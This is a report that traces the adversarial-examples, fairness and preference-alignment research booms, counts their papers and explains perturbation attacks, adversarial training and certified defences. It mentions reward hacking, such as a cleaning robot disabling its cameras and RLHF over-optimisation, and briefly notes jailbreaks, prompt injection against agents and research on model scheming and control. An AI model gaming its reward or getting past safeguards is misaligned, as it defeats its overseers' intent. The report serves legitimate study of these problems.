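# Adversarial examples, fairness and preference alignment: three academic booms and what they gave AI safety

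## Three research booms and the concerns behind them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Three times since 2014, academics in the field have taken up a concern about such models and produced thousands of papers on it within a few years. This report calls each of these rapid rises in papers on one problem a boom. The adversarial-examples boom came first and was about inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, most often slightly altered copies of inputs the model handles correctly. The fairness boom began in 2016 and was mostly about whether a model's errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. The preference-alignment boom began after 2022 and is about how to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on people's choices between answers.

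Research on severe risks from AI has long been small compared with academic machine learning, so a boom in a related academic field could help it a great deal. To judge whether the three booms did, we need to ask whether researchers turned each original concern into a score they could improve from paper to paper, and what methods, findings or trained colleagues reached the people who work on severe risks. We also need to ask what the two older booms give us reason to expect from the third.

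In this section, risk-focused work means research aimed at severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of control, deception by models or misuse for mass harm. A safety framing is broader and presents research as a way to prevent harm of any size from AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed dataset or test with a score that researchers use to compare methods. A problem is tractable if an academic group can make steady, checkable progress on it with the resources it has. Lowering a classifier's error rate on ten thousand altered pictures of digits is tractable in this sense, but showing that a machine much cleverer than its designers will do what they intended is not. A benchmark can make a problem tractable, but sometimes it does so by replacing the problem people were worried about with an easier one.

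### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a December 2013 paper by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, set off the boom in research on adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make an otherwise accurate image classifier give a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, and the altered picture was hard to tell from the original. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

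Random noise is much less effective than these tailored changes. A classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the figures, but far smaller tailored changes made it get every image wrong. The changes also carried over between models. The team trained two networks on separate halves of the digit images and built altered images against the first. After the team enlarged the distortion somewhat, the same images made the second network err 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for random noise of equal size.

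The 2013 paper treated these failures as a scientific puzzle. It described "blind spots" and asked how a network that generalises so well could fail on pictures indistinguishable from ordinary ones. It did not consider an attacker or mention security or safety. It also suggested training on the altered images, since adding them to the training data lowered one small network's error on ordinary digits. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, later explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) why interest grew when it did. Around 2013, models began to match people on several benchmarks. Before that, mistakes were so common that hardly anyone was interested in another way of producing them.

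Security researchers, by contrast, had started with the attacker. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get it past a spam filter while leaving it readable. Real spammers were misspelling telltale words and padding their messages with innocent ones. From 2005 they moved the text into attached images, and when filters began extracting text from images, they added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli complain that the newcomers after 2014 were rediscovering known phenomena, and they have a good case that the security work came first. The threat was at least a decade old, and the boom came when people working on deep networks, the large models then taking over the field, became interested in it.

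The safety framing came about three years after the trigger, in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). Goodfellow and five co-authors called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety that can be addressed in the short term". They imagined an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as something else. They granted that safety research usually concerns the much harder problem of making agents far more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended, but they linked the two problems because even simple algorithms already behave in ways nobody intended.

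That argument by analogy has a gap, because the altered stop sign requires a person who wants the car to fail, whereas the worry about very capable agents doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. A year later, Goodfellow himself described the standard small-perturbation test as a "toy game", useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but not a current problem in applied security.

### Fairness

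In May 2016 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published "Machine Bias", a report on COMPAS. US courts used this commercial score to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. ProPublica's reporters compared scores with later arrest records in a Florida county. Among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants had received a high-risk label about twice as often as white defendants. The company that sold COMPAS replied that, by a different statistic, the score treated the two groups alike.

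The dispute over fairness is older than the use of computers in courtrooms. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in American employment and in institutions with federal funds, and people immediately began to ask whether standardised tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces how the testing profession responded. T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave a first formal definition of test bias in the 1960s. She checked college admission scores against later grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Others objected to her definition, and by 1973 Nancy Cole had proposed a criterion that machine-learning researchers would publish again in 2016 as "equality of opportunity". Outside the testing profession, the Association of Black Psychologists went further and called for a moratorium on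 standardised testing in 1969.

Research on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have stopped soon after March 1976, when a leading journal of educational measurement devoted a whole issue to fairness. The researchers had many criteria, some of which contradicted each other, and no technical basis for choosing among them, because each rested on a view about what society owes to whom. Cole concluded that "there were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness". Hutchinson and Mitchell wrote their history hoping to help machine learning avoid the same outcome. This is only one case, and their explanation of why the work ended is an interpretation of what the participants said, but it is the nearest thing to an earlier boom on the same problem that has run its full course.

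Fairness differs from the other two booms because most of its researchers spoke of discrimination, not safety. They did not get their concern from people worried about advanced AI, and many would have resented the suggestion. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) describe AI safety and AI ethics as two camps with separate origins. They trace AI safety to arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a machine with general intelligence could threaten human existence. AI ethics grew out of longer traditions of studying how algorithms affect society, and gained force when systems already in use began to cause documented harm. Fairness research fits a safety framing well enough, since a defendant who stays in jail because of a wrong score has been harmed by a machine's prediction, but it is not risk-focused work and its researchers rarely claimed it was.

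### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier that year, its researchers had published InstructGPT, a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people choose between outputs, and engineers fit a second model, called the reward model, to those choices. The engineers then train the language model to score well on the reward model. In their survey of later methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) trace this approach back through InstructGPT to a 2017 paper.

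Six safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, wrote that paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They argued that many goals are hard to write down as a formula. Nobody knows the right formula for scrambling an egg, for example, and an agent that maximises a rough one may not do what the person wants. They linked this problem to then-recent concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, citing Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell.

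Their solution was to show a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and ask which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers, and the agent learned to earn the predicted reward. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and half an hour to five hours of their time was enough for most of the video games and simulated robots in the trial. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, though the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward for it by hand.

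OpenAI and DeepMind both announced the work as safety research. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) opens with the dangers of getting a complex goal slightly wrong, and DeepMind (2017) presented the work as the first result of a joint effort in technical AI safety. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and they describe scaling it up to deep networks as their main contribution. They also give a reason for the work that is unrelated to danger. Agents are more useful if they can learn goals that nobody can specify, so anyone who wanted a better product could adopt the method for that reason alone.

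### Where *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* put them

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) can be used to check how close each concern was to safety as safety researchers saw it. Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it to interest the wider field. On its release, Olah (2016) complained in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier talk of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. Amodei, Olah and colleagues therefore limited the paper to accidents, meaning harm that designers did not intend, and chose five problems they thought were ready for experiment.

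"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates five problems with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase (side effects) or turn off its cameras so that it detects no mess (reward hacking). It has to manage with few human judgements of its work (scalable oversight), must not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and may have to clean a factory floor after training in offices (distributional shift).

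Preference learning falls within this list. Under scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes training a model to predict the human's evaluations, so that the agent can learn from few real ones, and suggests Atari games as a test. It adds that progress on this problem would probably help reinforcement learning whether or not it helped safety. Two of its authors, Christiano and Amodei, published an Atari experiment of this kind a year later.

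"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, only partly covers adversarial examples. It names six sources of reward hacking, one of which is a reward that depends on a learned concept, such as whether a room is clean. If a neural network judges cleanliness, the agent may stumble on inputs that the network badly overrates, without any human attacker. The paper lists resistance to such inputs as one of ten possible remedies, but warns that it addresses only part of the problem. Human attacks, like those on spam filters and the stop sign, appear under "security" in a closing list of related topics.

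"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions fairness in its closing list of related topics, but not among its five main problems. Fairness gets one line, "How can we make sure ML systems don't discriminate?", and six references. The oldest is from 2008, so the research began before ProPublica's reporting. The paper calls the related topics urgent and promising, but says its own subject is accidents.

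The boundaries of AI safety later shifted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness first among four problems for the field, followed by monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Fairness was again not one of the headings. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and the 2016 one. Although robustness came first on the list, not everyone in safety was working on it. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, the safety community had often assumed that a solution to adversarial robustness would come naturally.

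### A word, a problem and a motive

Academics who take up a worry about AI can adopt its vocabulary, its technical problem or its motive, and much confusion about the booms comes from treating these as one thing. Those who adopt the vocabulary call their work "safety" or "alignment". Those who adopt the technical problem study, for instance, how to fit a model to human choices. The motive is to prevent severe harm, and it shows more in which failures researchers look for and what they would count as success than in what they write in their introductions.

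The problem, the word "safety" and the motive can each occur without the others. Szegedy and colleagues studied the problem of adversarial examples without using the word or having the motive, and OpenAI's researchers applied the word later. Fairness researchers had an equally serious motive, but it concerned a different harm. Only preference learning had all three from the start, in the work of the same six people.

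A boom can look more like safety research than it is, because it is easier to count the words in papers than to identify the motives behind them. Raheja and Pochhi begin their survey by calling alignment with human preferences essential for "safe and beneficial AI deployment". Most of the failures they classify matter to engineers but don't involve loss of control or misuse for mass harm. For example, answers grow longer because length earns reward, outputs lose variety, and good answers become less probable during training. But the survey also covers over-optimisation, in which training raises the learned reward while the real quality of the answers falls. This closely resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, though their example was a cleaning robot rather than a chatbot.

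## How large each boom was and what its papers studied

The adversarial-examples boom has produced by far the most papers of the three. By September 2026, researchers had posted about 16,500 papers on adversarial examples to arXiv, the site where most of them share work before or instead of publishing it formally. Ten large conferences accepted nearly 1,800 papers on fairness and discrimination from 2020 to 2025. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count for preference alignment. The closest substitute is a count of about 400 papers on alignment training at the same ten conferences, which probably misses much of the work. These totals come from different sources and use different definitions, so they allow only a rough comparison.

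### Adversarial examples

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking proposed defences, kept a public list that aimed to include every arXiv paper on adversarial examples. Carlini (2018), a page last updated in November 2019, said the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to *New pages*, Waseda University's announcement that a research group there would continue the list. The group trained a simple text classifier on Carlini's entries and runs it on new arXiv papers every week. In tests, the classifier scored a paper from the list above a paper from outside it 99.8% of the time. By 1 September 2026, the classifier had added 2,806 papers.

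Carlini's list gained at most 12,700 papers in the almost six years after November 2019, or roughly 180 a month. The continuation has gained about 240 a month, including 226 in August 2026. The boom is still going after more than a decade, but the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean it has sped up. Waseda University lists every paper that its classifier rates at 40% or higher, and Carlini may have been stricter.

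The count depends even more on how the subject is defined. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran a different classifier over 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses the wider label "adversarial machine learning", which usually also covers attacks such as tampering with training data. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* page counts 8,984 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China, or 27% of the world total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. Chinese output more than doubled over the period while American output fell by 9%, so a reader of mainly American work could easily have thought the boom was fading.

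Research on adversarial examples still mostly studied images in 2021, but many researchers say it has since moved to language models. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers from three years at six leading conferences and journals, and even the papers in general machine-learning venues mostly tested their ideas on vision models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the shift to language models in *Position*. Attackers of these models write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards, or use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read.

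The counts support the weaker claim that work on language models has joined the work on images without replacing it. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) draws on a database of 932 arXiv papers about language model attacks and safety, from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. The database has no published rule for inclusion and may miss papers. Still, 932 papers in three and a half years is far fewer than the 2,806 that Waseda's classifier found in one year. In August 2026 that classifier picked out papers on clothing that hides its wearer from person detectors, a sheet of paper that can hijack a robot, and injected instructions that mislead AI agents using phone apps. However, the classifier was trained on an older list, so it probably undercounts the newest kind of work. When the August papers are ranked by the classifier's confidence, the first title about a purely text-based language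 model comes 22nd.

Growth stopped in at least one older branch, which studied attacks on models that work with tables of data, such as network traffic records. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed these attacks and found that the number of papers on them rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, then levelled off as interest in large general-purpose models grew.

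Whether the boom was mainly about attacks or defences depends on where the papers appeared. In the 2021 survey, about 74% of the papers at machine-learning venues dealt with defence, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined the papers cited by security surveys and found more attack papers than defence papers in every year since about 2016, with the widest gap in 2021. The gap seems to narrow after 2022, but surveys take years to write and publish, so recent papers are missing from them. One likely reason for the difference between the fields is that machine-learning reviewers look for methods that improve a score, as defences do, whereas security reviewers have traditionally welcomed new attacks.

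A field can also produce far more papers than ideas. Carlini and colleagues narrowed their 10,000 papers to 1,652 possible defences, using a broad filter to avoid missing any. Of these, 211 had public code and differed enough from each other to need separate attacks. Many papers were excluded for lack of code, but there was also a lot of repetition. Dozens of variants of adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs, differed only in training details, so an attack that broke one would very likely break the others.

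### Fairness

The most careful count of fairness papers is in Lenders and Oloo's *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024). They searched a general index of scientific papers, a database of legal sources, and the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, the two best-known conferences on the ethics of AI. Their search for phrases such as "fair machine learning" in titles and abstracts returned 6,027 papers. They then went through the titles, read the abstract where a title was unclear, and kept 1,570.

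This is an undercount. The two researchers dropped the search phrase "bias in machine learning" because "bias" is also a statistical term and brought in too many irrelevant papers. As a result, they probably missed papers on stereotypes in language models, since those papers often use the word "bias" instead of "fairness".

Lenders and Oloo found that only 12% of fairness papers in 2016 dealt with a particular domain, such as health care or criminal justice. By 2023 this had risen to 28%. They used a strict standard. Many papers propose a general method for reducing bias and test it on the COMPAS data that ProPublica made famous. Lenders and Oloo counted these as papers about criminal justice only if they went further, for example by consulting experts in the domain or considering its laws.

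Public scandals influenced which domains researchers studied. Papers on criminal risk scores increased after ProPublica's report, and papers on hiring increased after 2018, when the public learned that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favored men.

Few fairness papers looked closely at the people who might suffer discrimination. About 10% of the 2023 papers focused on a specific group, up from 2–6% in 2017–2019. Lenders and Oloo found eight papers published over fifteen years on discrimination against people with disabilities. Most of the literature treated race or sex as a column in a dataset, without examining how discrimination on that basis had come about.

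The papers also covered a narrow range of technology. In 2018, 64% of them were about classification, in which a model sorts cases into categories such as high risk and low risk, and by 2023 the share had fallen to 46%. Lenders and Oloo acknowledge that the generic search terms may have exaggerated the share, but other researchers had already complained of the same narrowness. Only 13 papers in the review were about generative AI, although the review covers little of the period after ChatGPT's release. The typical fairness paper thus studied a yes-or-no decision, using a public table of data and a short list of groups. A small academic team can make steady progress on such a problem without access to a court or a bank.

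FAccT grew quickly at first. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) counted 224 papers from 2018 to 2021, 186 of them full-length. Fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics, though accountability became more common over time. By the method used in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which covers ten conferences, FAccT accepted 70 papers in 2020, 74 in 2021, 174 in 2022, 144 in 2023, 167 in 2024 and 206 in 2025. That is almost a threefold rise in five years, but the ten conferences grew by the same factor, so FAccT's share of their papers did not rise.

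Silva and Oduro found 4,226 papers on AI ethics at ten conferences, about two thirds of them at general conferences on machine learning or language processing. Of the 4,226, 1,778 were about fairness and discrimination: 883 on how AI distributes things like jobs or loans, 690 on stereotypes and social bias, and 205 on systems that work less well for some groups. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, which implies growth from about 130 fairness papers in 2020 to nearly 500 in 2025.

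### Safety papers at ten conferences

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences had accepted for their main programmes from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences are about machine learning or AI in general, three about language processing, and three about ethics and society. Silva and Oduro collected the papers to test an argument that the prevailing definition of AI safety leaves out harm to Black people, not to compare research booms.

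A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classified the paper as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. It put 8,374 papers in ethics or safety. A closely related model then reviewed these and removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side note, leaving the 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, taken from the policies in which leading AI companies say what risks would make them act. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They classed research on making ordinary image classifiers robust as reliability, so the safety count excludes most of the adversarial-examples boom.

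| Year | All accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 34 to 1,282. Part of this rise reflects the growth of the conferences, which accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If safety had grown only as fast as the conferences, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025. Safety's share of accepted papers rose 13-fold, from 0.49% to 6.36%. The 2020 count is so small that a few classification errors would change these ratios a lot. If the classifier had missed ten safety papers that year, the true rise in the number of papers would be 29-fold.

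The number of ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between roughly 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by growing faster at the same conferences.

Silva and Oduro found that only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, more than half appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. The low count in safety is partly due to the classification rules, which put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva and Oduro recognise this problem and also coded the words that each abstract uses for racial harm, whatever its class. Only three of the 254 described that harm in the language of safety.

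To check the labels their main language model assigned, Silva and Oduro had a second model, from a different developer, label samples of the papers again. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers passed and the models would often agree by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to such lopsided data, was 0.79. One of the two researchers then judged the disagreements and sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases.

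Of the study's labels, the side-note test comes closest to measuring motive, but it is the least reliable and can measure only how researchers present their work.

The definition of safety affects the results more than these errors do. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from a co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller, who count robustness and explanation as safety. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. The two studies agreed on ethics about 81% of the time. Researchers therefore seem to share an idea of AI ethics but not of AI safety.

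### Preference alignment

Silva and Oduro found 398 papers on alignment training, or 18% of all the safety papers in their study. This count is the closest available proxy for the size of the preference-alignment boom, which includes work on RLHF and its popular successor, direct preference optimization (DPO). Like RLHF, DPO trains a language model on human choices between answers, but it uses a single loss function and no separate reward model. Silva and Oduro don't break the count down by year, but 85% of all the safety papers in their study date from 2024 and 2025, so most of the 398 probably do too.

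Silva and Oduro list rules for several borderline topics, including social bias, interpretability, privacy and robustness, but not for papers that train models on preferences without a safety motive. Those papers fall under a general rule, which classes a paper as safety work only if safety is at least as important as its other goals. A paper that presents a variant of DPO as a way to produce answers people prefer more often, or to make training cost less, therefore belongs in general machine learning, with other work on performance and efficiency.

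The true number of preference papers at these conferences is therefore likely to be well above 398. Some of the 398 may not belong in the count, however, because the first reading kept papers when in doubt. Alignment training is also the only topic under the heading "Capability Control & Unlearning", so some of the papers may be about making models forget dangerous knowledge, which need not involve preferences. Disagreement between the models is a smaller concern, because they agreed on a paper's topic group 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83, and alignment training is a group of its own.

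The rules for what counts as safety were looser for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. An interpretability paper counted whenever it gave general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studied a toy model. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 761 papers, almost twice as many as alignment training. But preference papers had to show a safety goal, which most interpretability papers did not have to do, so we can learn little from these counts about which field is bigger.

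About 17% of the abstracts of alignment-training papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The rest could concern catastrophic risk, since Silva and Oduro did not count catastrophe alone as social harm. But 37% of all safety abstracts described no harm of any kind.

### How much of the growth concerned severe risks

Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3% of the total, were mainly about the dangers that risk-focused researchers talk about most. Of these, 14 were on scheming and deception by models, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on control (ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries) and one on biological risks. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

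The count of 28 understates the risk-focused work at these conferences because it includes only papers whose primary topic was one of the four. Another 422 papers were about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and some of those attacks test whether a model will help with serious crimes. The 113 papers on scalable oversight addressed one of the five concrete problems that Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. Even a generous count comes to only 199 papers, or 9%, after adding scalable oversight, the theory of rational agents, monitoring, and experiments on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

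The validation also leaves the number 28 less secure than the number 398, because Silva and Oduro measured agreement between models on broad groups of topics, not on a category with one or two papers in it. Yet even if the true number were three times as high, it would be under 4% of safety papers. A bigger problem is that they left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where AI companies and safety nonprofits publish much of their work on deception and dangerous capabilities. The count covers only what academic conferences accepted, and the proportion there was tiny.

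A count like this also gives every paper the same weight. The 2017 paper on human preferences by Christiano and colleagues would add one to the total, as would the latest small variant of DPO, although a family of training methods descends from the 2017 paper. A few papers on control could end up mattering more than hundreds on interpretability, or they could have no effect.

Researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations produced most of the growth, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong. Using its own definition, it counted 9 safety papers at machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 954 in 2026. Five of the 2019 papers and 150 of the 2026 papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the analysis tracked. The number of linked papers therefore grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from more than half to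 about 16%. The analysis argues that improving the quality and relevance of outside researchers' work would now help more than recruiting more of them.

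## Robustness defined as resistance to small changes in an image

Researchers built most of the early defences against adversarial examples for one kind of attack, in which the attacker takes an ordinary test image and changes each pixel very slightly. The original worry was much broader, because it also covered inputs that don't look ordinary. Researchers narrowed the problem in several steps, each for a practical reason.

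### From the worry to a formula

To measure how often an attacker succeeds, a researcher needs the correct label for every image the attacker submits. The ordinary test images already have labels, but paying people to label each new attack image is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore gave each altered image the label of the original. If the attacker may change a photograph of a frog only slightly, the altered photograph still shows a frog. According to Goodfellow, the limit on changes was meant to keep these copied labels correct, and it is a common misconception that it was meant to keep the changes invisible. He wanted the limit to be as large as possible without changing what the image shows.

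Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then defined a slight change by limiting how far each number in the image could differ from the original. They argued that a sensible classifier should ignore differences too small for the image format to record. Digital images often store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which discards any difference smaller than one step.

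A test that became standard uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The attacker may move each number up or down by at most eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is 8/255 of the range, or about 3%. Mathematicians call the size of the largest single change the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and researchers call the set of permitted images around an original a norm ball.

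Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker and the defender into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change, and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each image that makes the loss as large as possible. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over all images, and the defender then picks the parameters that make the average as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1939.

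The formula gives a score called robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the attacker makes the worst permitted change. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers usually run the best attack they have and report the share of images that the network still labels correctly. This result is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack might cause more errors.

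### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem strange that a 3% change could matter, but a simple case shows how it can. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "frog" if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the total moves each input by 8/255 in the harmful direction, which is down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Every input then pushes the total the same way, and the shift is

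$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose that someone moves each input by the same amount but tosses a coin for the direction. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

A photograph with a total of 0.5 would still be classified as a frog after the random change, but the attack would lower its total to −0.46. Random changes would typically have to be 55 times larger to do as much damage, and changes of that size would exceed the whole range from black to white. This is why Szegedy and colleagues found noise so much weaker than tailored changes. The attack's advantage also grows with image size. It is about 388-fold at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger photographs.

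Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers design them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. If so, a very crude attack should work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss, then changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises it. On handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images. The permitted change was far larger than the smallest difference the images could record, but people could still read the digits.

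The team also found a defence in the same experiment. Training this kind of network on a mixture of ordinary digits and freshly attacked ones cut its error rate under attack to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger caps, a network adversarially trained against this one-step attack could learn to resist it while remaining defenceless against an attack that took several smaller steps. They therefore trained against the stronger attack, projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point in the norm ball and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss. After each step, it brings any pixel value that has moved beyond the cap back to the cap. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 on each training image, then adjusted the network to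 label the resulting images correctly. This training takes several times as much computation as usual, since the attack has to run again whenever the network changes.

This procedure solves the formula only if the attack finds something close to the worst permitted change, and there is no general guarantee that it does. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

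Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, so its robustness depended a good deal on the strength of the attack. They called its accuracy under attack "still far from satisfactory", though their network for handwritten digits kept 89.3% accuracy under a much larger cap on changes to each pixel. They published their code and invited others to break both networks.

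Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has risen steadily over nine years but has reached only 74%, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified defences. The record network learned from 300 million artificial images and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The team that built it fitted a trend to its results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

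### Why the problem suited academics

An academic group could start on this problem with a public dataset and a network small enough to train on its own machines, without an industry partner or any knowledge of how criminals work. The attack used gradient descent, which every machine-learning researcher already used to train networks. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk about the field's history, Carlini describes gradient descent as basically the only way to make adversarial examples. Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot also released a free library of attacks, CleverHans, which OpenAI recommended to anyone trying to break their own models.

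The formula also made claims of robustness testable. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a defence needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the frog with a ship. With a cap of 8/255, anyone can check the claim and use a single number to see whether a new method beats the last one.

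The LessWrong post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that researchers chose these attacks because they were easy, with a definition that fits in one short equation, and because papers about them were fun to read. These are guesses about motive, but they fit with the many near-duplicate defences that Carlini and colleagues later found in the literature.

### Certified defences

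A network that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified defences are meant to solve this problem by proving that no permitted change to a particular image can alter the network's answer. For example, if the linear classifier above gives a photograph a total above 0.96, no change within the cap can bring that total below zero. The answer is then guaranteed to remain "frog", which it would not be with a total of 0.5.

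For deep networks, one popular approach limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the winning class's lead is too large for any permitted change to erase, the image is certified, meaning that no such change can alter its label. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it both labels correctly and certifies. Mangal, Leino and colleagues prove in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that this share is a lower bound on accuracy under any permitted attack, provided that images of different classes are far enough apart for the task to make sense.

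The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen limit, measured in the chosen way. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes certified networks with up to a billion parameters and reports better results than earlier work on almost every measure. The exception is the strictest CIFAR-10 test, where a 2022 method remains ahead with 49.0% certified accuracy. That test limits the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values) to 108/255, or about 0.42. Changing all 3,072 input values by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so this kind of certificate does not cover the standard attack at full strength.

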